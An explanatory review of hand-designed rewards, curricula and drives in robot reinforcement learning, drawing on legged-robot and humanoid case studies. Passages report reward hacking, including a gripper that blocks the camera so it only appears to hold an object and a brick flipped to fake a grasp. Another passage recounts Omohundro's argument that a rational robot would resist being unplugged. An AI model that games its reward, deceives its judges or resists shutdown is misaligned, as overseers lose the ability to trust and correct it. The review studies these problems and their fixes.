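# Hand-designed rewards, curiosity and self-preservation in robot learning

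## What is a reward, and what is a built-in drive?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its total numerical score. It suits robots because some skills, especially walking, are easier to score than to program. The score comes from a formula called the reward function, which gives the robot a number at every time step. For most walking robots, an engineer writes this formula by hand, and it has to account for almost everything the designers want.

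Most of the reward formula concerns the job, such as moving at the requested speed without thrashing the joints. A designer can also add lasting motives that are not part of the job, usually called drives. The two that matter most here are curiosity, which rewards the robot for meeting something new, and self-preservation, which rewards it for staying charged, cool and upright. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has drawn up a list of drives to hard-wire into future machines. The two questions here are how much simple hand-written rewards can achieve, and whether it is worth adding drives that might turn out to be useless or dangerous.

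### Once round the learning loop

The Unitree Go1 is a four-legged robot cheap enough that many laboratories own one. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) taught one to walk using a typical set-up.

The robot collects 48 numbers fifty times a second. They cover the velocity and rotation of its trunk, the direction of gravity relative to the trunk (which shows how far it is tilting), the speed a user has asked for, the angle and speed of each of the twelve leg joints, and the twelve commands from the previous step. The policy, a small neural network, turns these numbers into a target angle for each joint, and a faster controller converts the targets into motor torques. According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026), walking policies usually run at about 50 to 200 cycles a second and the motor layer at 200 to 1,000,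 and target angles make early trial and error easier than raw torques would. To make early learning easier still, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz scale the network's outputs down to a fifth and add them to the normal standing pose, so an untrained policy makes small movements around a stance instead of large, erratic ones.

All this happens first in simulation, with 4,096 copies of the robot running at once on one graphics card. After each command, the simulator works out where the body has moved and returns the next 48 numbers and the reward for that step. This repeats until time runs out or something, typically a fall, ends the episode early, which is called a termination. The simulator then puts the robot back on its feet and starts a new episode. Physical robots are harder to reset. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*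 that legged robots fall easily and that no reliable mechanism exists for returning them to a known starting position.

What the learning algorithm tries to make large is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and for the Go1 it is 0.99. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 60 percent of its full value, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 percent. The weights on all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, equivalent to 100 steps, or two seconds, of full reward. Training of this kind therefore gives little weight to rewards more than a few seconds away, which does not harm walking.

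To improve the policy, the algorithm needs to know whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. "Usual" is the job of the value function,

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right],$$

the return to expect from situation *s* if the robot carries on with its present policy π. Nobody can write this function down for a real robot, so a second neural network, the critic, learns to estimate it. After each batch of experience the algorithm compares what followed every action with what the critic had predicted. Actions that led to more than the prediction become more probable in similar situations, and actions that led to less become rarer. The critic meanwhile corrects its predictions on the same data. The usual algorithm for legged robots, proximal policy optimization (PPO), takes small steps and keeps each new policy close to the last.

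Dowdy and Chagas Vaz ran 5,000 rounds of this in about three hours, then put the policy on the physical Go1 with no further training, which is called sim-to-real transfer. The robot followed speed commands about as well as the manufacturer's controller, and it stumbled but stayed upright through three increasingly hard kicks. The loop clearly works, although three kicks are a limited test.

### The parts of a reward

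Engineers usually build the reward as a weighted sum of terms. Ha and colleagues note that there are no general rules for choosing the terms; the engineer picks them and tunes the weights. With a drive added, the sum looks like this:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \sum_i w_i r_i + \beta\, r_{\text{int}}$$

The task reward, $r_{\text{task}}$, measures how well the robot does what the designer wants. For a robot told to walk forward, it is based on forward speed. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use 5 · exp(−|error|), where the error is the difference between the requested and actual velocity. This gives 5 for a perfect match and about 1.8 when the robot is off by one metre per second. The exponential keeps the reward between 0 and 5, which makes training steadier.

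The middle sum holds the shaping terms, which guide learning towards a usable version of the task. A common one punishes jerky motion. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as the squared difference between consecutive commands, summed over the joints:

$$\|a_t - a_{t-1}\|^2$$

A reward can include terms for things people don't want for their own sake, such as smooth joint commands in a robot dog. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used an unsquared smoothness penalty with a weight of −1.5, because they found that the robot walked better at high speed with a heavier penalty than other groups use.

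The last part, $r_{\text{int}}$, is an intrinsic reward, which depends on the robot's own observations, predictions or internal state and not on success at the task. The weight β sets how much it counts. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) describes this kind of weighted sum as the main way to combine the two kinds of reward. For example, the reward for a walking humanoid in *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) includes a novelty bonus, with weight 2.0, for unfamiliar combinations of foot position and terrain. Without the bonus, the simulated robot was too cautious about falling and barely lifted its feet, even though another term rewarded lifting them.

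Suppose the Go1 is moving 0.2 metres per second slower than asked, its trunk is tilted by 10 degrees, and its commands have changed by 0.5 since the last step. The speed term adds 4.09, the smoothness penalty subtracts 0.75, and a tilt penalty with weight −5 subtracts 0.87. Leaving out the other terms, the total is 2.47. The learning algorithm receives only this total, so it cannot distinguish the terms that define the job from those added to help. When two terms conflict, their weights determine how much each one counts.

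Designers don't agree on what the weights should be. The full Go1 reward has five positive terms and fourteen penalties, and its largest positive weight, 10, is for stepping in a regular gait, twice the weight on speed. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026), each penalty contributes ten to a hundred times less than the task terms, which reportedly avoided much of the tuning. The two rewards can't be compared exactly, because the Go1 figures are weights and the others are contributions, but they reflect quite different ideas of how much help a task needs from other reward terms.

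Rewards also differ in how often they give information. The speed term is a dense reward: every fiftieth of a second, it shows whether the robot is doing slightly better or worse. A sparse reward is given only on success, for example 1 when the robot reaches the far side of the room and 0 at every other moment. An untrained Go1 will fall over long before it gets there, so every return is zero, the critic learns to predict zero, and no action looks better than any other. Aubret and colleagues consider such problems almost impossible for a learner that explores by undirected random variation. Their example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which gives a reward only when the player finds an object or reaches the exit of a room.

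Dense rewards have drawbacks too. Aubret and colleagues observe that to reward every step towards a goal in a maze, the designer must already know the shortest path, which is what the learner was supposed to find. A dense reward can also specify too much about how the robot does a task. Frey and colleagues warn that rewarding a robot for tracking a set speed can stop it from learning to jump a gap, and they count sparser rewards for reaching a position among the promising remedies. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* uses roughly this approach. Two of its task terms reward the robot for being in the right place and facing the right way at the end of the episode, however it got there, though another term still rewards moving towards the goal.

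### Shaping terms, drives and instrumental goals

A robot may stay on its feet for any of three reasons, and arguments about robot motives go wrong when people confuse them.

The first possibility is a shaping term, such as the tilt penalty in the Go1's reward. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz want a robot that goes where the user steers it, and penalizing tilt helps produce one. If the robot learned to walk just as well without the penalty, they could remove it without losing anything they cared about.

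Staying upright can also be a drive if the designer rewards the robot for being on its feet whatever its current job, and even when it has none. This robot may go slowly on a wet staircase even when ordered to hurry, which the designer accepts because a fall could wreck an expensive machine. The simplest term of this kind is the alive bonus, a fixed reward for every step on which the episode has not ended in failure. *Shape Your Body* (2026) includes two such bonuses of 0.05 each, alongside a reward of up to 3.0 for matching the requested speed and turning rate. Bonuses that small can hardly compete with the task reward, but if they were a hundred times larger, staying upright would be the robot's main goal.

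A robot can also learn to stay upright when its reward doesn't mention falling or balance. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated four-legged "ant", a standard test body, whose only reward is proportional to its speed to the right. The episode ends when its torso touches the ground. The ant settles into running to the right without falling, because it gets no more reward after a fall. With the Go1's discount factor, an ant that earns 1 per step stands to lose 100 by falling over. Staying up is here an instrumental goal, which means it is worth having only because it helps achieve something else. If falls did not end the episode, and the ant could slide along on its back just as fast, it would have no reason to stay up.

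The same review describes a second ant that is rewarded for varying its actions and movements, with no reward for speed. It walks, jumps and spins. Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that it too must avoid falling, because a fall would end that variety. Two very different rewards thus lead the ants to avoid falling, although neither reward includes a term for it.

On a flat floor, all these robots would behave alike. An instrumental goal can be identified from the reward function because it has no term there. Shaping terms and drives are harder to tell apart, since both are weighted numbers in a sum. They differ in the designer's purpose, which becomes clear when the robot's job changes, because the designer removes a shaping term that no longer helps but keeps a drive.

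Researchers use "drive" in different senses, which makes the distinction harder to follow. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the word familiar in debates about AI risk, where he used it for instrumental goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His later paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. A perfectly rational robot would try to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot wins no games, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving. Omohundro derives a tendency to explore in the same way, as a search for more resources, so curiosity can be instrumental too. His argument is about an idealized reasoner and is not based on an experiment. The Go1 has very little basis for such reasoning, because its horizon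 is two seconds and none of its 48 inputs describes a power switch. Moreno-Bote and colleagues use "drive" for a temporary need, such as thirst, that serves one permanent objective and fades once the animal has drunk.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

"Intrinsic" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to information or to the body. *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) uses the first sense, connecting intrinsic motivation with spontaneous exploration and curiosity. Aubret and colleagues similarly use a strict definition, under which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest comes mainly from comparing pieces of information, whatever those pieces mean. The second sense covers rewards for keeping charge, temperature or damage within safe limits.

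Rewarding a robot when its battery gauge reads high gives it a body-based motive, because the reward depends on what the reading means for the machine. The same gauge can support curiosity instead if the reward comes when the reading differs from the robot's own prediction.

Some researchers keep the word for the first use only. Gianluca Baldassarre, a psychologist and roboticist quoted in *Learning autonomy in two or three steps*, counts motives that arise from the body's needs as extrinsic and those that arise from changes in skill and knowledge as intrinsic. For Moreno-Bote and colleagues, a reward is intrinsic only if it depends on the agent's own policy, so a fixed reward for battery charge is extrinsic even though the signal comes from inside the body. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) uses a looser test, under which a reward is intrinsic if it comes from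 what the agent itself observes during its lifetime, so a reward based on a battery gauge qualifies.

Social robotics uses the term "intrinsic motivation" in nearly the opposite way to Baldassarre. According to *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, research in the field that uses the term has mostly been about meeting the robot's internal needs, with one exception that used errors in predicting social events. Two papers may therefore both report that intrinsic motivation helped a robot learn when one tested novelty and the other battery charge, and evidence that one of these helps doesn't show that the other does.

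## How does a simple reward teach a robot to stand and walk?

*Learning to Coordinate Behaviors* (Maes and Brooks, 1990) describes how a six-legged robot called Genghis learned to walk from a reward for moving forward and a punishment whenever its belly touched the ground. Genghis already had a set of small programs, called behaviours, for moving its legs, so it only had to learn when to run each one.

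Each behaviour learned separately when to run, without a central controller. It tracked whether running was correlated with reward at all, and searched for the conditions in which running brought reward most often and punishment least often. For example, swinging a leg forward works while the neighbouring legs hold the body up, but can drop the robot on its belly when they don't. Maes and Brooks tested the method on the robot itself, which learned to coordinate its legs and walk forward.

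Such a crude reward could work partly because a six-legged robot can always keep three feet on the ground, so it never has to balance. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, Taylor tried the same algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot, which could not learn to coordinate its legs well enough never to fall over. When a four-legged robot lifts one leg, its weight has to stay inside the triangle formed by the other three feet. Taylor also built a physical version but ran out of time to test it.

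### Rolling over, standing and walking in an hour

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) gave a four-legged robot a harder task and no ready-made leg movements. Their Unitree A1, an older relative of the Go1, started on its back and had to roll over, stand up and walk at a set speed. It learned to do this on the physical machine, without a simulator. The policy sent new target angles to the robot's twelve motors twenty times a second.

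The reward is a sum of five terms:

| Term | Formula | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | (cos θ + 1)/2, where θ is the tilt of the trunk | 1 |
| Hips | 1 minus the average distance of the four joints from −0.2 radians | 1 |
| Shoulders | the same, for the shoulder joints | 1 |
| Knees | 1 minus the average distance of the four joints from 1.0 radian | 1 |
| Forward speed | 5 × (share of the motion that is forward × speed/0.3 + 1), with speed/0.3 capped at 1 | 10 |

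A term counts only while every earlier term is at least 0.7, and otherwise it counts as 0. The terms' maximum values add up to 14, the figure Wu and colleagues report. Their paper prints the upright term with −1 instead of +1, but this must be a mistake, because the term could then never rise above 0 and the other four would never count.

A robot on its back scores 0, and a robot on its side scores 0.5. Once the trunk is within about 66 degrees of upright, the first term reaches 0.7 and the hip term starts to count. The hip term reaches 0.7 when the hips are, on average, within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of the standing pose. The biggest jump comes when the knee term also reaches 0.7, because the speed term then switches on at 5 even if the robot is standing still. A robot that stands perfectly but doesn't move therefore gets 9 of the 14 points. It gets the last 5 by walking straight ahead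 at 0.3 metres per second, and going faster adds nothing.

The staging makes the robot earn its rewards in the right order. Otherwise, an A1 that wriggled across the floor on its back would earn some of the speed reward and might get better at wriggling. Under the staged reward, the robot can score from its starting position only by tilting its trunk towards upright, which random leg movements sometimes do.

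Within five minutes the robot could roll off its back and land on its feet. Twenty minutes later it could stand, and after about an hour it was moving forward at the right speed with a pronking gait, in which all four feet leave the ground together. Wu and colleagues then pushed it with a large pole. Within ten more minutes of learning, it could withstand light pushes or quickly roll back onto its feet.

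The robot's success also depended on the learning algorithm. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, trained with the same five reward terms for the same time and learned only to roll over. During that training, the researchers had to free the robot's legs from a position in which they had locked. Dreamer, the algorithm that succeeded, first trains a world model, a network that predicts the effects of each command and the reward that will follow. The policy then practises on thousands of predicted 16-step sequences at a time, so an hour of real movement provides far more than an hour of practice. The published learning curve comes from a single run, and people moved the robot back whenever it reached the edge of its training area.

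### Why graded feedback matters

Wu and colleagues also used Dreamer on a robot arm with a much sparser reward. The arm got 1 point for grasping a ball, lost 1 for letting go of it in the same bin, and gained 10 for dropping it in the other bin. It made little progress in the first two hours and took eight hours to reach 2.5 balls a minute. (*World Models* (2026), a survey, gives ten minutes for this task, but that is how long the quadruped took to adapt to pushes.) The arm also had to find the balls in camera images, so the sparse reward is only part of the reason it learned more slowly than the quadruped.

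For walking, designers can avoid the problem by grading the speed. A common term is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(v_{\text{cmd}} - v)^2}{0.25}\right)$$

where $v_{\text{cmd}}$ is the requested speed and $v$ the actual one. If the request is 1 metre per second, this gives:

| Actual speed (m/s) | Graded reward | Reward for exact success only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0 |
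| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

A robot early in training that lurches forward at 0.2 metres per second scores about four times as much as one that stays still, so training makes the lurch more likely. In the right-hand column, the same lurch gets no reward.

The reward doesn't rise evenly with speed, though. Speeding up by 0.1 metres per second adds 0.16 to the reward for a robot already moving at 0.5, but only 0.02 for one at rest. If the requested speed is 3 metres per second, a robot at rest gets about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and a small lurch changes that too little for any learner to use. The formula is technically a dense reward, but for a robot just starting to learn, it works like a sparse one. The Go1's term from the last section, exp(−|error|), falls off more gently and would still give 5 percent of its maximum at that error.

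Designers usually deal with this shortage of early reward by using a curriculum, a training schedule that starts with easy tasks and makes them harder. *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes failures at high speed to the shortage, and raises the requested speeds only as the robot earns enough reward at the current ones. It also tracks forward speed and turning rate together, because most requests that are high in both are physically impossible. The speeds can instead be raised on a fixed timetable, but an engineer then has to retune it after any change to the robot's surroundings or the learning algorithm, because such changes affect how fast the robot learns.

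*DeepWalk* (2021) used a timetable to train a two-legged robot. In the first episode, the robot had to walk straight ahead at one fixed speed, and the range of speeds and directions then gradually widened. Starting at a speed well above zero encouraged the robot to walk instead of stand and kept it from learning to slide its feet.

Standing still is a tempting solution for any robot whose reward contains penalties. Suppose the beginner's lurch costs 0.10 in penalties for jerky commands and high torques. Its total is then 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02, which is worse than the 0.02 it would get for doing nothing. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports this failure on a small four-legged robot and cures it with a schedule on the reward itself:

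$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{vel}} - k_c\, r_{\text{pen}}$$

The factor $k_c$ starts at 0 and rises slowly to 1. The robot first learns to follow the requested speed in any way it can, then learns to do it neatly.

Training can also make the terrain harder as the robot improves. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 4,000 simulated copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal on square tiles of terrain, each with a difficulty level. A robot that walked off the edge of its tile restarted one level higher, and one that covered less than half the distance it should have at its requested speed restarted one level lower. Steps grew from 5 to 20 centimetres and slopes from flat to 25 degrees. Robots that completed the top level restarted at a random level so that they did not forget how to walk on easier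 ground. A reward with nine terms was enough for all the terrain. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for uneven terrain, and the policy then worked on a physical ANYmal.

### Teaching a humanoid to get up

Getting up is harder for a humanoid than for a quadruped. A humanoid has to push with its arms, fold its legs under itself and rise without toppling, and random movements almost never produce that sequence. Many earlier systems gave the robot a recorded or planned motion to follow. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces HoST, a method that doesn't use one. HoST trains a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 metres tall with 23 motorized joints, to stand up from the ground, a platform, a slope or a position against a wall.

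HoST divides the task into stages by the height of the robot's base. Below 0.45 metres the robot is righting itself, from 0.45 to 0.65 metres it is rising, and above 0.65 metres it is standing. Some reward terms apply only at certain heights. For example, the robot is rewarded for keeping its shins vertical only once its base is above 0.45 metres, since a robot lying down could not do it usefully.

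The reward has 27 terms in four groups. Two task terms reward a high head and an upright trunk. Ten style terms discourage postures such as twisted hips and feet set far apart. Nine regularization terms penalize rough or strenuous movement. The last six reward the robot for standing quietly once it is up.

With a single critic, all 27 terms would go into one sum, and a group with large, noisy rewards could drown out the others. HoST instead gives each group a critic of its own. Each critic estimates the advantage of every action, meaning how much better it turned out than expected, but only for its own group. The algorithm then puts the four sets of advantages on a common scale before adding them:

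$$A = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{A_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of group $i$'s advantages in the current batch, and $w_i$ is the group's weight. With a weight of 2.5 for the task group and 0.1 for regularization, the task group now counts roughly 25 times as much, whatever the size of the raw rewards.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training with the same reward but only one critic. Success fell to 0 percent on all four kinds of terrain. With four critics, it was 99.5 percent on flat ground, 99.8 percent on the platform, 94.2 percent against the wall and 98.5 percent on the slope, over 1,250 simulated attempts each. However, the single critic used weights chosen for four, so retuning 27 weights might improve its results. Huang and colleagues give the labour of such tuning as one of their reasons for using four critics.

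Even with four critics, a robot can't be rewarded for a movement it never makes, so early in training HoST pulls the simulated robot upwards with 200 newtons, nearly 60 percent of its weight. The pull acts only when the trunk is close to vertical, so the robot first has to sit up by itself. Each time the robot ends an episode with its head high enough, the force drops by 20 newtons, until it reaches zero. Without the pull, the robot learned to stand up only from the platform, and replacing the pull with a curiosity bonus helped somewhat but not enough. HoST also tightens the limits on the robot's commands as the robot improves, because without such limits it learned to get up too violently for real hardware.

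The style terms affect whether the robot can stand up, as well as how it moves. When Huang and colleagues removed all ten, the robot still stood up 99.2 percent of the time on flat ground, but its success rate fell to 21.4 percent on the slope and 0 percent against the wall. Tests on flat ground alone would have made the terms seem cosmetic.

On the physical G1, the policy succeeded in all 20 attempts, five in each of four settings. A version trained without a smoothness rule succeeded in 11, and in none of the five on the slope. The rule, which is separate from the 27 reward terms, penalizes the neural network for giving very different commands in nearly identical situations. The robot also made three attempts to stand up with each load. It succeeded every time with loads of up to 10 kilograms, and twice with 12 kilograms.

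The transfer still took some adjustment by hand. The real joints delivered less torque than the simulated ones, so Huang and colleagues raised the stiffness settings of the hips and knees. Outdoors, the robot sometimes bumped into its surroundings when getting up from a seat because it could not sense them. Training the robot from face-up and face-down positions together also made it worse at getting up from either.

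### Walking with fewer than ten terms

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, went in the opposite direction. Rewards for humanoid walking often have more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune. Seo and colleagues added a term only when they could not do without it, and ended up with fewer than ten:

- rewards for matching the requested speed and the requested turning rate
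- a term for lifting the swinging foot to a set height
- a penalty for straying from a default pose
- penalties for feet that point in different directions or cross over
- an alive bonus at every step
- a penalty for tilting the trunk
- a penalty for abrupt changes in the commands

The same speed-tracking reward teaches the robot to walk and to stand, with no separate term for standing. In a fifth of cases, the training program sets the target speed to zero, so the robot is rewarded for staying where it is.

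All the penalties start out weak and grow as the episodes get longer. An episode ends when any part of the body other than a foot touches the ground, so longer episodes mean that the robot is staying up. This schedule is like the one for Solo12, except that the penalties grow with the robot's progress rather than with time. A robot that falls after half a second is penalized only lightly for clumsy movement, and the penalties increase once it is steady enough to move carefully.

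With this reward, simulated versions of two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, learned to follow speed commands over rough ground while the simulator pushed them. Training took 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The policies then ran on the physical robots.

Seo and colleagues' experiments don show whether the short reward caused the short training time, because they did not train the same robots with a 20-term reward. They compared algorithms, numbers of updates and discount factors. With the same reward, PPO, which discards experience after each update, learned more slowly than the algorithms they chose, which reuse it. A discount factor of γ = 0.97, which limits the total weight on the future to about 33 steps, suited walking, while copying a recorded dance needed 0.99. They argue that a short reward, with fewer weights to tune, lets an engineer try many settings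 quickly and see which ones matter on the real robot. They show the walking policies on real robots in videos but don't report the number of trials or falls, so this hardware evidence is weaker than Huang and colleagues' 20 attempts.

### Gaits that nobody specified

A reward can be shorter still if one of its terms does the work of several. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained an A1 in simulation with three:

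$$r = r_{\text{forward}} - 0.04\, \tau^{\top}\dot{q} + r_{\text{alive}}$$

The forward term penalizes the robot for missing its target speed, drifting sideways or turning. The alive bonus is just large enough to cancel the penalty for standing still. In the middle term, $\tau$ holds the torques of the twelve joints and $\dot{q}$ holds their speeds. Multiplying each torque by its joint's speed and adding the results gives the mechanical power the robot uses.

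The reward has no term for the order in which the feet should move. Fu and colleagues trained three separate policies, identical except for the target speed, and each produced a different gait. At 0.375 metres per second the robot walked, lifting one foot at a time. At 0.9 it trotted, with diagonally opposite legs moving together. At 1.5 it bounced, spending about half of each cycle in the air. All three gaits appeared again on the physical A1.

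Each gait uses the least energy at a different speed. Fu and colleagues checked this with a conventional controller that could be set to walk, trot or bounce. Walking used the least energy per metre at low speeds, trotting at intermediate speeds and bouncing at high speeds. Biologists had found a similar pattern in horses. Penalising energy use therefore favours whichever gait is most efficient at the robot's target speed. The learned gaits used 65 percent less energy per metre than the conventional controller at the lowest speed, 47 percent less at the middle one and only 3 percent less at the highest. The conventional controller was a fairly weak baseline because it was not designed to save energy when swinging the legs.

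Policies trained without the energy term tapped the ground with rapid little steps. They moved forward in simulation, but the fast joint movements could have burned out real motors. With the term, several quantities that other designers penalize separately, including torque, foot slip and joint speed, fell during training even though this reward had no specific penalties for them.

Fu and colleagues also compare their robot with animals using the Froude number, $v^2/gh$, where $v$ is speed, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $h$ is hip height. Animals of similar shape but different size tend to change gait at similar values. The A1's values of 0.06, 0.32 and 1.11 are very close to those of sheep. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number depends only on speed and hip height, and the researchers chose the three speeds in advance. The training did, however, produce a suitable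 gait at each speed.

The energy term also failed in two ways. When Fu and colleagues trained a single policy for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it kept trotting at speeds where this wasted energy. They had to train the three specialists first and have the general policy imitate them before it could change gait smoothly. And when they kept the same reward but replaced the slightly bumpy training ground with a perfectly flat floor, all ten training runs produced tilted, unstable gaits.

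### How simple is a simple reward?

That last result is awkward for anyone who judges a recipe by the number of terms in its reward. Designers also put a good deal of knowledge into the rest of the training set-up, and the four main recipes distribute it differently:

| Recipe | Reward terms | When an episode ends | What changes during training | Posture supplied by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 5 | never; the robot gets up by itself | terms switch on at 0.7 | target angles for hips, shoulders and knees |
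| Fu and colleagues | 3 | trunk too low or too tilted, or after 1,000 steps | nothing, for one speed | commands are small offsets from a standing pose |
| Huang and colleagues | 27 | after 500 steps | pulling force and command limits shrink | target height and upper-body pose |
| Seo and colleagues | fewer than 10 | ground contact by anything but a foot, or after 20 seconds | penalties grow | default pose |

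The rules for ending an episode can restrict a robot's behavior as strictly as a penalty. Fu and colleagues stop the episode when the trunk pitches by more than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Their reward has no tilt term, but the robot still learns to keep its back level, for the same reason the simulated ant in the last section learned not to fall.

Rudin and colleagues restart each robot after 20 seconds, however well it is walking. If the critic treated this restart like a fall, it would learn that good walking sometimes leads to a sudden loss of all future reward, for no reason the robot could observe. To prevent this, they add the critic's own estimate of the missing future reward when time runs out, and add nothing after a fall. They found that popular software packages did not distinguish between the two cases.

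Designers also randomize the physics in simulation to prepare the policy for a real robot whose exact weight and friction are unknown. Huang and colleagues change the trunk's mass by −2 to +5 kilograms and delay commands by up to a tenth of a second. Seo and colleagues vary mass, friction, delays and motor settings, and push the robot every few seconds. Only a robust policy does well across all these versions, so the designer does not need to write a reward term for robustness.

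Moving knowledge out of the reward can make that knowledge easier to check. An engineer can look up or measure physical quantities such as a range of friction or a maximum tilt, whereas the weight on a smoothness penalty has meaning only in relation to all the other weights. But this move may hardly reduce the total amount of engineering. *Booster Gym* (2025), a software package for the same T1 humanoid that Seo and colleagues used, exists because getting a trained policy to work on a robot involves so many implementation details, and reward design is only one of the things it supplies.

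Recent work has not settled on rewards with few terms either. The Go1 reward that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz published in 2026 has nineteen terms, about twice as many as Seo and colleagues needed for a humanoid. Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design*, the documentation for a pair of robot legs, describes its reward as "compact", though it has at least thirteen terms, some of them on their own schedule.

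## How do hand-written rewards go wrong?

A hand-written reward is an engineer's attempt to describe a job in numbers. Training reinforces any movement that scores well, even if the engineer didn't intend it. When a robot scores highly without doing what the engineer meant, researchers call it reward hacking, and it can happen without the robot trying to cheat.

### Circling bicycles and flipped bricks

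Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Suppose a bicycle earns one point per metre of progress towards a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. A lap with a radius of 30 metres takes it 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back, so it earns 60 points and ends up where it began. It can repeat this for ever. Circles of the right size are also very stable on a bicycle, which helps a learner that still falls over.

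A mistake in measurement can do similar damage. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. A reward only for the finished stack was too sparse for the arm to learn anything, so they added partial rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick and 0.25 for getting the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, compared with 1 for the stack. The height test was meant to detect grasping, since a brick should only be that high if the arm is holding it.

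In one version of Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking task, the program used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. A point on the underside, for instance, rises when a brick turns upside down without being picked up. In another version, the arm held the brick but would not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. The full reward includes a term that rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approaches its place on the other one. The final policies completed the stack from 95.5 percent of 1,000 random starting positions.

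Replacing the formula with human judgement does not remove the problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was closer to the behaviour they wanted. A neural network learned to predict these choices by scoring each moment of a clip, and a simulated robot trained on those scores. About an hour of human time was enough to teach it a backflip, which is hard to describe in a formula.

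OpenAI reported in 2017 that in another environment, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training keeps a robot from exploiting errors in the network's predictions of what people will approve of. New comparisons would not have helped here, because the network's predictions were correct and the judges needed a better view to see that the robot wasn't holding the object.

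Huang and colleagues' 2025 humanoid got up too violently for real hardware unless they limited its commands, a fix made outside the reward. The reward did penalize rough movement, but so lightly compared with what it gave for getting up that a violent success could easily outscore a gentle failure.

### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

Penalizing the bicycle for riding away from the goal almost fixes the problem. A small example shows what is missing.

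A robot can be at A, far from its goal, or at B, next to it. From B it can go on to the goal, which gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode, or return to A. A naive designer adds 1 point for every move from A to B. With γ = 0.99, a robot that shuttles between the two places for ever collects

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9801} \approx 50.3$$

Going straight to the goal gives a return of 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. The best policy under this reward never reaches the goal, and the goal would have to be worth about 50 points to change that.

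Now suppose the designer also subtracts 1 point for every move back to A. The penalty arrives one step after the bonus, so it counts for only 0.99, and each round trip still gains 0.01. An endless series of round trips adds up to about 0.5. That is harmless next to a goal worth 10, but it could outweigh a small or distant reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that removes the profit entirely. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each situation that rates how promising it is. For a step from situation *s* to situation *s′*, the robot then receives the extra reward

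$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the example, let Φ be 1 at B and 0 at A and at the goal. Moving to B earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Moving back earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes a step later. The round trip therefore adds zero.

| What the robot does from A | Task reward only | With the naive bonus | With potential-based terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttles between A and B for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 0 |
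| Goes to B and then to the goal | 9.9 | 10.9 | 9.9 |

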